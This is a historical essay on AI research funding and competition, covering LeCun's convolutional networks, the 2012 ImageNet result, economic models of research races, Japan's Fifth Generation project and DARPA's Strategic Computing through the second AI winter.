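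Researchers who kept working on neural networks depended on funders with their own reasons for supporting them. AT&T supported Yann LeCun's work on convolutional networks at its Bell Laboratories because it wanted machines that could read cheques. These networks look for the same small feature at every position in an image, which avoids the perceptron's trouble recognizing a square that has moved. By the late 1990s, LeCun's networks were reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland relied largely on Swiss public research grants.

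Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gives researchers time and pays for them to meet, helped recruit him. In 2004 it agreed to fund a programme under his direction that also included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The funding was small by the standards of ARPA in the 1960s, but the programme kept the three in regular contact while most of their colleagues worked on other things.

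### ImageNet, 2012

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began assembling ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. An annual contest based on it began in 2010. Programs trained on about 1.2 million images and then had to classify new photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. An answer counted as an error only if a program's five guesses were all wrong. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. The leading entries applied a simpler learning method to hand-designed image features.

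In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition with a convolutional network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best team. Part of the gap came from extra training images, but without them the network's error rate was still only 16.4%.

Other entrants changed methods within a year. The organisers reported that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014.

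The contest is better evidence of the effect of demonstrating feasibility than Wilbur Wright's flights at Le Mans, because the method was already public. LeCun had published a convolutional network trained by backpropagation in 1989, so for more than twenty years anyone could have read how to build one. Most computer vision specialists did not try until they saw one win by ten percentage points. Krizhevsky also released his code, which made the network much easier to copy, so the effect of belief still cannot be fully separated from that of know-how.

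The sceptics' doubts had some basis, because the network of 2012 could not have existed much earlier. It had 60 million weights, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network of 1989, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics processors, chips made for video games. The training took very roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would have taken the Control Data 7600 about 1,600 years.

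## Economic models of research races, from 1979

Most entrants to the ImageNet contest switched to the winner's method within a year of its success in 2012. In the mid-1960s, able researchers left neural networks after several years of failure. Since 1979, economists have used mathematical models of both kinds of decision to work out when a rival makes a lab work harder and when it makes the lab give up. Most of these economists were thinking of companies competing for a patent, but the reasoning applies to any research race, a contest in which most of the reward goes to whoever reaches the goal first.

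In these models, a theorist can change one thing, such as the number of rivals or what they can see of each other's work, and hold everything else constant. However, the models cannot show what anyone actually did.

### Paying for a chance of discovery

The standard starting point is Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In its model, a lab's spending determines only its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if it has not done so yet. A lab with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year takes ten years on average to succeed. If the labs' luck is independent, their hazard rates add up, so two such labs wait five years on average for the first success. The first to succeed takes the whole prize, and each lab has an even chance of being first.

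Call a lab's hazard rate *x*, the total for all labs *X*, the prize *V* and the interest rate *r*. Loury's labs pay the whole cost of their research, *C*(*x*), at the start, so each expects to gain

*xV* / (*r* + *X*) − *C*(*x*).

In Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, the labs instead pay a cost *c*(*x*) every year until somebody wins. Leaving out a fixed entry fee, each expects to gain

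(*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *X*).

This small change reverses one of Loury's main results, that each lab chooses a lower hazard rate when another rival joins. Lee and Wilde found that each lab chooses a higher one. In the example below, the prize is 100 and the interest rate is 5%. The cost is either 1,200*x*² paid once or 375*x*² paid every year. These costs are set so that, with two labs, each lab chooses the same hazard rate in both versions.

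| How labs pay | Number of labs | Hazard rate of each | Average wait for the discovery | Average total spending per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start (Loury) | 1 | 0.097 | 10.3 years | 11.2 |
| | 2 | 0.100 | 5.0 years | 12.0 |
| | 3 | 0.092 | 3.6 years | 10.1 |
| Every year (Lee and Wilde) | 1 | 0.076 | 13.2 years | 28.4 |
| | 2 | 0.100 | 5.0 years | 18.8 |
| | 3 | 0.111 | 3.0 years | 13.8 |

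When labs pay at the start, they lose the money whether they win or not. A third lab makes it more likely that the other two have paid for nothing, so they buy less. (The first rival can still raise effort slightly, as it does here. Loury's result applies from two labs upwards.)

When labs pay every year until one of them wins, each lab compares the value of winning now with the value of staying in the race. If a win brings 100 and a place in a two-lab race is worth 25, winning is a gain of 75. A third lab reduces the value of a place to 17, which raises the gain from winning to 83, so each lab is willing to pay for more speed.

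Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warned against reading too much into the contrast, because it compares a one-time payment with a yearly one. In the example, a third rival makes Lee and Wilde's labs each spend more per year but less in total, because the race ends sooner. Real labs pay for buildings at the start and for salaries as they go. When Vickers combined the two kinds of cost, another rival could either raise or lower each lab's effort.

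In all of these models, the discovery comes sooner when more labs compete. Loury also found that, for a given number of labs, each spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its success would hurt the others' chances.

### Pre-emption and leapfrogging

In these first models, a lab's hazard rate depends only on its current spending, so ten years of unsuccessful work give it no advantage over a newcomer. Vickers pointed out that they are not really models of races, "for in races past efforts do matter".

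Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let the hazard rate grow with experience. They assumed that the prize could support one lab but not two, that each lab could see how much experience the other had, and that one had started slightly earlier. The second lab then drops out immediately, however small the lead. The argument works backwards:

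1. Research loses money at first and pays only once a lab has enough experience. At some point a lab would expect to profit from continuing even if its rival stayed in.
2. The leader reaches that point first, and after that it will not leave.
3. The follower would still expect a loss if both continued, so it would have to leave then.
4. Both labs can foresee this at the start, so the follower has no reason to begin.

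The follower gives up, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has some way of pulling ahead. The economists called this leapfrogging and described two ways it could happen. If the research has several stages, a less experienced lab may finish the first stage before its rival by luck. Or if each lab learns about the other's progress only after a delay, the follower can catch up before the leader notices.

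The model with a delay shows how much the gap matters. Suppose a goal takes eight steps, and in each period a lab can take one step for 5 or two steps for 12. The prize is 100. A lab working alone would take one step at a time and finish in eight periods, at a cost of 40. Two labs that are level would each take two steps at a time and finish in four periods. Each spends 48 for an even chance of the prize, so its expected gain is 2, and together they spend 96 to win 100.

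If one competitor falls two steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to one step at a time. A follower only one step behind may quit or sprint, and the leader sometimes sprints too in case the follower does. As the delay gets shorter, a smaller gap is enough to make the follower quit.

A close rival therefore doubles the speed of research, while a leader that is far ahead ends the race and then has no need to hurry. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), where luck plays no part, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition has an effect only in the first stage, if at all. A lab may have the advantage because it is closer to the finish, values the prize more, is more patient or works more efficiently. In related work described in his thesis, Vickers found that a competitor gains an advantage from aiming to stop its rival from winning.

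These results depend on second place being worth little. The argument for dropping out did not apply to Stalin after Hiroshima, because an atomic bomb was still worth a great deal to the Soviet Union even though the United States had built one first.

### The discouragement effect

When luck plays a larger part, a lab that falls behind usually slows down instead of quitting. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reports similar results for a two-stage race. The discouragement effect is the drop in a competitor's effort when it believes it is too far behind to win.

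In one version of the race in Vickers's thesis, which resembles a tug-of-war, a lab wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead. Both labs keep making some effort until the end, but once one takes the lead, effort falls markedly and the leader will very probably win. A large lead can therefore slow both the follower's work and overall progress towards the goal.

The effect is not universal. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey by one of the economists behind the 1983 model, compares a secure leader to a boat that stays in front by blocking the others' wind. He also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past work keeps raising the chance of success, so the leader can coast on what it already knows while the follower may spend more to catch up. Gilbert concludes that predictions about a race depend on precisely how spending and experience lead to discovery.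 Results from laboratory experiments are also mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players who were level tried hardest and followers least, but in *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment named after Harris and Vickers's article, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

A company that already profits from an older technology gains less than a newcomer would from a discovery that replaces it, because the company loses its existing income. It therefore has little reason to hurry if nobody else is likely to succeed. If a newcomer threatens to make the discovery first, the company may have more to lose than the newcomer has to gain, and so more reason to speed up. It may also put its effort into improving the old technology. Filatrella and De Liso (2019), in *Predicting one type of technological motion*, model this "sailing-ship effect", named after the faster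 improvement of sailing ships once steamships appeared in the 1820s.

### Learning from failure

Everyone in the models so far knows that the goal can be reached. Later economists dropped this assumption, so in their models each year without success is evidence that the goal may be impossible.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its approach can work. If it can, the lab's hazard rate is 0.1 a year; otherwise it is zero. The prize is 100 and the research costs 2 a year. The lab's expected return each year is its belief × 0.1 × 100, which covers the cost as long as the belief is above 20%.

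A workable approach would go *t* years without success with probability *e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, while an unworkable one is certain to. Since the lab began at even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

belief after *t* years = *e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup> / (*e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup> + 1).

The belief falls to 38% after five years and 27% after ten. It reaches 20% after about 14 years, and the lab quits.

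If the lab can also see an equally capable rival failing with the same approach, the evidence builds up twice as fast, so 0.2 replaces 0.1 in the formula and both labs quit after about seven years. Together they have still put in 14 years of work, but in half the time.

Quitting is sensible here, but it can be a mistake in hindsight. A workable approach has a 25% chance of producing nothing in 14 years of work, so labs that follow this rule abandon a quarter of the workable approaches they try. The groups that left neural networks around 1965 may have made this kind of mistake. Once a lab has quit, its belief that the approach is workable should stay at 20%, because no further attempts are failing. The lack of neural network results in the 1970s was therefore little extra evidence against the approach.

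*Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) also lets labs adjust how much they spend, so they cut back as they grow more pessimistic and may eventually leave. Malueg and Tsutsui found that, for any given belief, more rivals tend to make each lab work harder. But the number of labs also changes how fast beliefs move, which can offset this effect, so a lab with more rivals may be spending more or less at a given date.

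If labs can learn from each other's experiments and don't have to be first to benefit, each is tempted to let the others run the experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this temptation and finds that people who can all see one another's results experiment less as a group than would be best for them.

### When a rival's success revives effort

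A rival's progress can encourage a lab even in a winner-takes-all race. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, pointed out that a rival's success at an early stage discourages the lab by putting it behind. Choi summed up the encouraging reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?", since the success also suggests that the problem is easier than the lab had feared.

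Suppose the lab in the example has given up, and a more stubborn rival then completes the first of two stages. This proves that the approach works, and each lab now has a hazard rate of 0.1 at whichever stage it is on. The lab that gave up can win only by finishing both stages before the rival finishes its second. It has an even chance of finishing the first stage in time and, if it does, an even chance of finishing the second in time, so it wins one time in four and its expected prize is 25. It takes five years on average for one of the labs to finish a stage, which costs the returning lab 10. Half the time it must then compete for a second stage at the same average cost, so its total expected cost is 15. Ignoring interest, its expected gain is 10, so it should go back to work.

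If the rival had a bigger lead, with one stage left while the returning lab had three, the returning lab would win one time in eight. It would expect 12.5 from the prize and 17.5 in costs, so it would stay out even though it now knew the goal was reachable. A feasibility demonstration therefore brings in more competitors when much of the work, or much of the reward, remains.

### Disclosing, hiding and exaggerating progress

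A lab that knows how others will react has a reason to control what they learn. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two companies working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A company that solves the first stage can publish the solution, which earns a reward but lets its rival start on the second stage too. It can instead keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone, but then it may have to share the reward if the rival also solves the first stage.

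A company that succeeds early should publish at once, because its rival will stay in the race for years and may find the solution itself. A company that succeeds later should keep quiet, because by then the rival is close to giving up and the news would persuade it to stay. A company that still has nothing after a certain time should quit.

Song and Zhao give a numerical example in which both companies start out 80% sure that the first stage is solvable. If one company would take ten years on average to solve a solvable first stage, each should publish a success that comes in the first year, hide one that comes in the next two years or so, and quit if it has had none after 2.9 years. Together they put in 5.9 years of work before giving up, while a company with no rival would put in 6.9. If the first stage is solvable, the chance that it gets solved is therefore 44% with two companies and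 50% with one.

Competition reduces the chance of success here because each company worries that its rival has already succeeded in secret, which would halve the value of its own success. But secrecy also makes a company lose hope more slowly, because silence is weaker evidence that the problem is impossible when rivals may be hiding results. If research costs a quarter as much, this second effect is larger, and two companies do slightly more work than one before giving up.

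Song and Zhao mention earlier work on other reasons a company might publish, such as to show strength and commitment, to scare off cautious rivals, or to prevent anyone else from patenting the idea. They also cite a model with the opposite timing, in which a result becomes more valuable as its owner develops it, so researchers hide it at first and publish once it is mature. Choi offered a related explanation for why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

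In the earlier example, a lab might also gain by exaggerating its progress if its rival has given up and will believe whatever it hears. Claiming to be two stages ahead would keep the rival out, but claiming to be only one stage ahead would bring it back, because it would also conclude that the approach works. A lab that wants its rival to leave might do better to publicise its failures, since the rival quits after seven years if it sees them and after 14 if it does not.

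Bluffing is harder if rivals can check a lab's claims. Fudenberg and colleagues ruled it out by assuming that each lab knows the other's position, at least after a delay, and ignores threats that the other would have no reason to carry out. Bluffing is also dangerous if the rival cannot accept losing. After Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, the Americans built more of their own. These models leave out investors and governments, to whom labs often exaggerate as well.

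### When the leader's effort helps the follower

In most contest models, the leader's extra effort makes the follower's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, showed that this comes from the formula that economists usually choose, in which a competitor's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. They used a formula that allows the opposite. If two labs put in efforts *x* and *y*, the first wins with probability

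½ + (*x* − *y*)(*c* − *b*(*x* + *y*) + *axy*),

as long as this is between 0 and 1. The numbers *b* and *c* determine how useful a lab's own effort is, and *a* determines how the labs affect each other. If *a* is positive, more effort by the lab that is already investing more weakens the effect of the other's effort, which Sorokin and Matros call suppression. If *a* is negative, it strengthens that effect, which they call empowerment.

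For example, suppose *b* is 0.1, *c* is 0.5 and the trailing lab's effort is 0.5. When the leading lab's effort is 1, a small increase in the trailing lab's effort raises its chance of winning by 40 percentage points per unit of effort. If the leading lab raises its effort to 1.5, this rate falls to 25 points when *a* is 0.2 and rises to 55 points when *a* is −0.2.

Sorokin and Matros use research as one of their main examples. Strong patents produce suppression, because the leading firm's extra research gives it more exclusive control. If knowledge spreads through imitation, licensing or staff changing jobs, the leading firm's work makes the trailing firm's research more productive. The public release of the winning ImageNet code in 2012 probably helped trailing teams in this way.

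Uncertainty about each other's costs reduces competitors' effort under suppression and increases it under empowerment. An organiser who wants the most effort should nevertheless reveal everything it knows about those costs under empowerment and nothing under suppression. When costs are known, total effort is highest at a moderate level of suppression.

The model does not follow a race over time. The "leading" lab is the one investing more, which may not be closest to the goal. Sorokin and Matros also acknowledge that a single number cannot show how much patents, imitation and hiring each contribute.

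### What the models leave out

Labs in these models work only for the prize, unlike Wilbur Wright on his gliding holiday or the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos out of curiosity. Economists can represent some of these other motives as a lower cost. If researchers enjoy the work enough that its yearly cost feels like 1 instead of 2, the lab in the example continues until its belief falls to 10%, which takes 22 years instead of 14. But curiosity can also change which problem people choose, and the models assume a fixed problem. Prestige is partly a prize for being first, but it can also drive people away from a subject, as when a colleague warned Nils Nilsson that neural networks could damage his reputation.

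A more serious problem is that the models leave out mistaken beliefs. They assume that labs may not know whether the goal is possible, but know how fast they would succeed if it were. Suppose the lab in the example wrongly thinks that its hazard rate would be 0.2. Because it expects quicker success, it treats each year of failure as stronger evidence against the approach, and it quits after 11 years, three years earlier than a lab with the correct figure. This may partly explain the disappointment with AI in the early 1970s, since researchers who had expected results within ten years had more reason to be discouraged than those who had expected to wait fifty.

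The models also cannot represent a false gap, because each lab knows that its rivals exist and usually knows how many there are. By contrast, the Americans who feared a German bomb in 1944 did not know whether they had a rival.

Most of the models treat the labs' luck as independent, so a second lab always adds to the chance of success. But if ten labs try the same method and it has a hidden flaw, they may all fail together. Vickers found that fewer labs stay in the race as their outcomes become more closely linked. The models also assume that spending always gives some chance of discovery if the goal is possible. That was not true for Hiram Maxim, who spent money on powerful engines for his flying machine when what he lacked was a way to control it.

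Finally, the winner in these models always gets something valuable, and developing it quickly harms no one. Economists and AI researchers have since built models in which rushing can cause a disaster.

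## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the second AI winter, 1981–1993

In the autumn of 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer that would use artificial intelligence. Americans took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large computing programmes, which their supporters presented as answers to Japan. These governments did not know how strong their rival was, whereas the labs in most economic models of research races do.

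The ministry called the plan the Fifth Generation project and in 1982 set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. John McCarthy visited ICOT and described it in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), which reviews a book about the project. He found about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on three-year loans from Japan's leading computer companies.

ICOT's machines would run logic programs, in which the programmer states facts and rules instead of listing steps, and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. For example, given that Aiko is Botan's parent, that Botan is Chie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can name Chie's grandparent. When several rules might apply, separate processors can try them at the same time, so ICOT planned a machine with 1,000 processors at a time when a typical large computer had one.

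Japan promised much more than faster logic. In 1982 it said its fifth-generation computer would think, talk and respond to voice commands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut*.

### Feigenbaum's alarm and McCarthy's objection

Most Americans who heard of the project did so through *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The book argued that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete.

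Feigenbaum told a congressional committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing", and he recommended DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one of the bodies that could respond. DARPA had long funded his research, and he had helped to found two companies that sold expert systems. He had an interest in the outcome, but he also knew the Japanese project better than most Americans did, and he may have been sincere.

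McCarthy expected part of the Japanese plan to succeed, because he considered building parallel machines for logic programs straightforward engineering. But he thought giving computers common sense required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he asked who at ICOT was working on common sense, he learned that nobody was.

McCarthy therefore thought that the United States should not respond with a project like Apollo. NASA's planners could foresee the steps to a Moon landing from the start, so they could push the work in the plan and cut everything else. Cutting everything else would be disastrous if nobody knew which research would matter. He wanted funders to choose among researchers' proposals instead. He also complained that too many students were already turning away from basic research in the hope of quick applications.

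### The responses

*Project START*, an article in a computing journal, lists MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT as responses to "Japan's challenge". DARPA's Strategic Computing was the largest American programme to follow the Fifth Generation project.

| Programme | Who ran it | Start | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982 | $400 million over ten years |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | American companies | 1983 | $300 million over eight years |
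| Strategic Computing | DARPA | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey Programme | British government and industry | 1983 | £350 million over five years |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Community and industry | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU over five years |

The ECU, a forerunner of the euro, was worth a little less than a dollar in 1984. These sums also paid for microchips and software engineering, so only part of the money went to AI. The Alvey money also restored some of the British AI research that had ended after Lighthill's survey.

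MCC owed the most to alarm about Japan. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies when he learned of the Japanese plan. Partly in response, the chairman of Control Data brought eighteen industry leaders together in Florida in early 1982. The companies agreed to pool research on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. Rivals that pooled research risked prosecution under antitrust law, but Congress reduced that risk in 1984.

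### Did Japan cause Strategic Computing?

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing but withdrew its support before they finished. They trace the idea for the program to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. Kahn believed that tight budgets in the 1970s had left good researchers short of work, and that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid advances. He took the idea to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing the Fifth Generation project. Money was available because President Reagan had begun a large increase in military spending.

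In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for about $650–730 million over six years and used competition with Japan to justify the amount. In his next draft, eight months later, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main rival, but the research goals changed much less.

Kahn and Cooper also went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted that he had made the trip to gather material for the argument.

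Some of the people who controlled the funding did believe in the threat from Japan. In April 1983 a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and should spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Reagan signed the programme into law on 8 December 1983.

Roland and Shiman attribute DARPA's programme to four causes: Kahn's technical vision, Reagan's military budget, the Japanese announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. They decline to guess whether it would have happened if any one had been missing. The sequence of events supports the narrower conclusion that Japan did not give DARPA the idea, but fear of Japan made Congress more willing to fund it and probably increased the budget. The belief that Japan was about to overtake the United States in AI was close to a false gap, except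 that Japan really was trying to do so.

The need for funding also changed the programme. Cooper insisted on military applications with target dates because he thought Congress would not pay for anything vaguer. Kahn objected, much as McCarthy had, that this was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. The final plan of October 1983 promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle management system.

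### What Japan built

By October 1989, when ICOT first showed its computer to American scientists and reporters, the project had changed direction. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, told the Los Angeles Times that the main goal was now parallel processing rather than understanding language. The computer did not talk. It had 16 processors and was about the size of two refrigerators. The Japanese said they had left a 64-processor version at home because it was too heavy.

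The scientists who saw the Fifth Generation machine at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, said it combined parallel hardware and logic programming better than American machines did. One of them pointed out that the project had further stages to come. Some American analysts were less impressed and called the project a disappointment.

The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992. The New York Times reported that the government had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and offered to give the software to anyone, including foreigners (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Japan's computer companies had little use for the technology. ICOT's plan had looked sensible in 1982, but ICOT had kept to it even as the industry moved in another direction. The clearest benefit was that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers had learned advanced computer science.

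McCarthy's forecast was largely right. The engineers built parallel logic machines, though by 1989 these were much smaller than promised, and nobody made the discoveries that the more ambitious goals required.

### What Strategic Computing built

DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. The results varied widely.

| Project | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
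| Autonomous land vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h on a scouting mission | Reached 20 km/h on a road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's assistant | Help a fighter pilot with navigation, tactics and failing equipment | Produced some useful parts; DARPA cancelled the rest |
| Naval battle management | Assess threats and plan operations | The Navy adopted two expert systems |
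| Speech recognition | Follow 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker | Met the goal |
| General-purpose expert system | Apply 30,000 rules at 12,000 rules a second | Nobody built one |

The land vehicle suffered most from the timetable. Clinton Kelly, who ran the military applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected and he compromised, but the schedule was still tighter than they thought realistic. DARPA then added an extra demonstration six months before the first planned one.

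The vehicle passed that test in May 1985, following a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. Two years later it steered round bushes and gullies on a route its software had planned. But its builders at the aerospace company Martin Marietta were always preparing for the next public demonstration and could not risk a failure with experimental equipment, so they bought what was already on the market. Most of the researchers who were supposed to supply them with better vision programs received their contracts later than the company did. In November 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told DARPA that the company was spending much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques.

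Kahn and Cooper had expected faster computers to solve much of the problem. Faster computers helped a great deal with speech, where researchers already had statistical methods that improved with more computing power, but much less with vision, because nobody had a reliable method for turning millions of pixels into a description of a scene. Carnegie Mellon's test vehicle, for example, sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads.

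Some results were still valuable. A program called DART planned the movement of American supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. Some people said it alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Expert systems were the part of AI that companies were most willing to buy. One of the best known, at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components each customer's computer needed. Such programs could save money but were expensive to keep up to date. The National Research Council describes them as "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one obsolete. When a company introduced a new product, somebody had to interview the specialists again and rewrite the rules.

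Larger systems were even harder to maintain, because a new rule might conflict with any of the old ones. A system with 2,000 rules, about the limit in 1983, has roughly two million pairs of rules. One with 30,000, the goal of the Strategic Computing program, has about 450 million. In most pairs the two rules don't interact, but programmers have to find the pairs in which they do.

DARPA hoped to avoid writing each system from scratch, so in 1984 it hired Feigenbaum's two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop general tools that a customer could fill with knowledge of any subject. Each company produced useful features, but neither could combine them into a tool that worked for every subject. Teknowledge's chief scientist, Frederick Hayes-Roth, concluded in 1993 that the expert systems of the time "had no hope" of producing general human-like intelligence. Both companies went back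 to building systems for one customer at a time.

The market for specialized AI hardware collapsed for a different reason. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had invented, and several companies sold expensive computers designed to run it. In the second half of the 1980s, general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, became powerful enough to do the same work. They could also run customers' other software, and their makers could spread development costs over many more buyers.

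Customers were leaving the language as well as the machines. General Motors, one of Teknowledge's main investors, wanted its software in C, a language that ordinary programmers used. DARPA's second contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the agency's money on the translation.

The collapse of the Lisp machine market is therefore weak evidence that AI had failed. A company could lose its hardware business because ordinary computers had become better at running AI programs.

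### The warning of 1984

Some AI researchers had predicted the trouble. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a debate at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky, who had both lived through the disappointments of the 1970s, warned that enthusiasm was out of control and disappointment would follow. Drew McDermott, also of Yale, described a worst case in which, over the next five years, Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, the new companies would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI.

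In the same year, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a criticism of DARPA's plan by Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist who opposed the military uses of AI, and his colleagues. They described the plan as a mixture of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and exaggeration (quoted in Salisbury, 2020, *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*). McCarthy had remarked in 1983 that publicity for AI seemed to follow a seven-year cycle.

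These warnings did not stop the boom. A company that expected a crash could still profit by selling before it came, and a laboratory that turned down DARPA's money would have left it for others.

### How cold was the second winter?

The first cuts had little to do with AI. At the end of 1985 Congress cut funding for military research, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. A new law to balance the budget then required automatic cuts, half of which fell on the Pentagon. Reagan exempted his missile defence programme, so other projects lost more. As with the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, researchers would have lost money even if their work had been going well.

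Doubts about AI's feasibility began to affect DARPA's funding in September 1987, when Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the agency's computing office. Schwartz had just argued in an encyclopedia article that AI had found no general principles and that expert systems worked through clever programming for narrow tasks. On his first trip to California, he gave each contractor fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. He let Teknowledge's and IntelliCorp's contracts continue, but made clear that the companies could not count on full funding to finish their work and would get nothing more once the contracts ran out.

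The totals in figures collected by the National Research Council do not show the deep cuts at DARPA in 1987 and 1988 that accounts of the second winter often describe.

| Federal spending on AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Strategic Computing's share | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| DARPA's basic research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

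Strategic Computing's AI spending fell by a fifth in 1987 and recovered the next year. DARPA's spending on basic research fell by 18% in 1988, but its spending on applied research rose by a larger dollar amount. The table ends before Schwartz's decisions had taken full effect. According to Salisbury, Strategic Computing's AI goals had disappeared by 1990. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which covered more than AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

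The AI winter hit companies harder. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989 and left the stock market in 1993 because hardly anyone was trading its shares. Yet businesses kept using expert systems. By 1997 more than 12,000 were in operation, and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year.

Other areas of AI grew. American patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting software changed. Speech recognition advanced steadily, and programs that reason with probabilities went into office software and medical tools.

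McDermott's prediction about names also came partly true. Users began to call expert systems "knowledge-based systems", and DARPA's plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved "machine intelligence" under the heading of software. Counts of projects labelled AI would therefore exaggerate the decline in the work itself.

### Effort and progress

The race increased research effort. Strategic Computing's budget was added to DARPA's existing research funding, and it roughly tripled annual spending on AI in Kahn's office, from $14 million to $44 million. One observer worried that the office would not have enough scientists to use the money. The United States eventually spent more than twice as much on Strategic Computing alone as Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, which had helped to justify the American programme.

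Progress towards the announced goal of machines with general intelligence was slight. The American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but much of that growth might have happened without Strategic Computing. Kahn and Cooper had judged the Japanese to be on the wrong path before the program began.

Extra money helped more where researchers already had a promising method, as in speech research. DARPA ended its large-scale funding of speech research in 1976 and resumed it in 1984 under Strategic Computing. DARPA tested every group each year on the same recordings, and groups from several countries quickly copied whatever worked best. Some researchers thought the tests discouraged unusual approaches. IBM had kept working on speech throughout, and Dragon Systems was founded in 1982, so the programme probably sped up an advance that was already under way.

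Parallel computing also advanced, though mostly for uses other than AI. DARPA helped a new company, Thinking Machines, develop the Connection Machine, which divided a problem among thousands of simple processors. The machine was hard to program and of limited use for AI, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. But the research contributed to the fast parallel computers that scientists used for simulations and weather forecasts. By the early 1990s DARPA had made such computers its main goal in computing.

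Strategic Computing's planners had also misjudged which methods would matter, as McCarthy had feared. After DARPA cancelled the land vehicle, Carnegie Mellon kept building self-driving vehicles. Its second one used neural networks, which the planners had discounted, and reached 62 miles per hour on a highway, far faster than Martin Marietta's vehicle had gone.

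## Superconductors, cold fusion and the rush after a claimed breakthrough, 1986–2023

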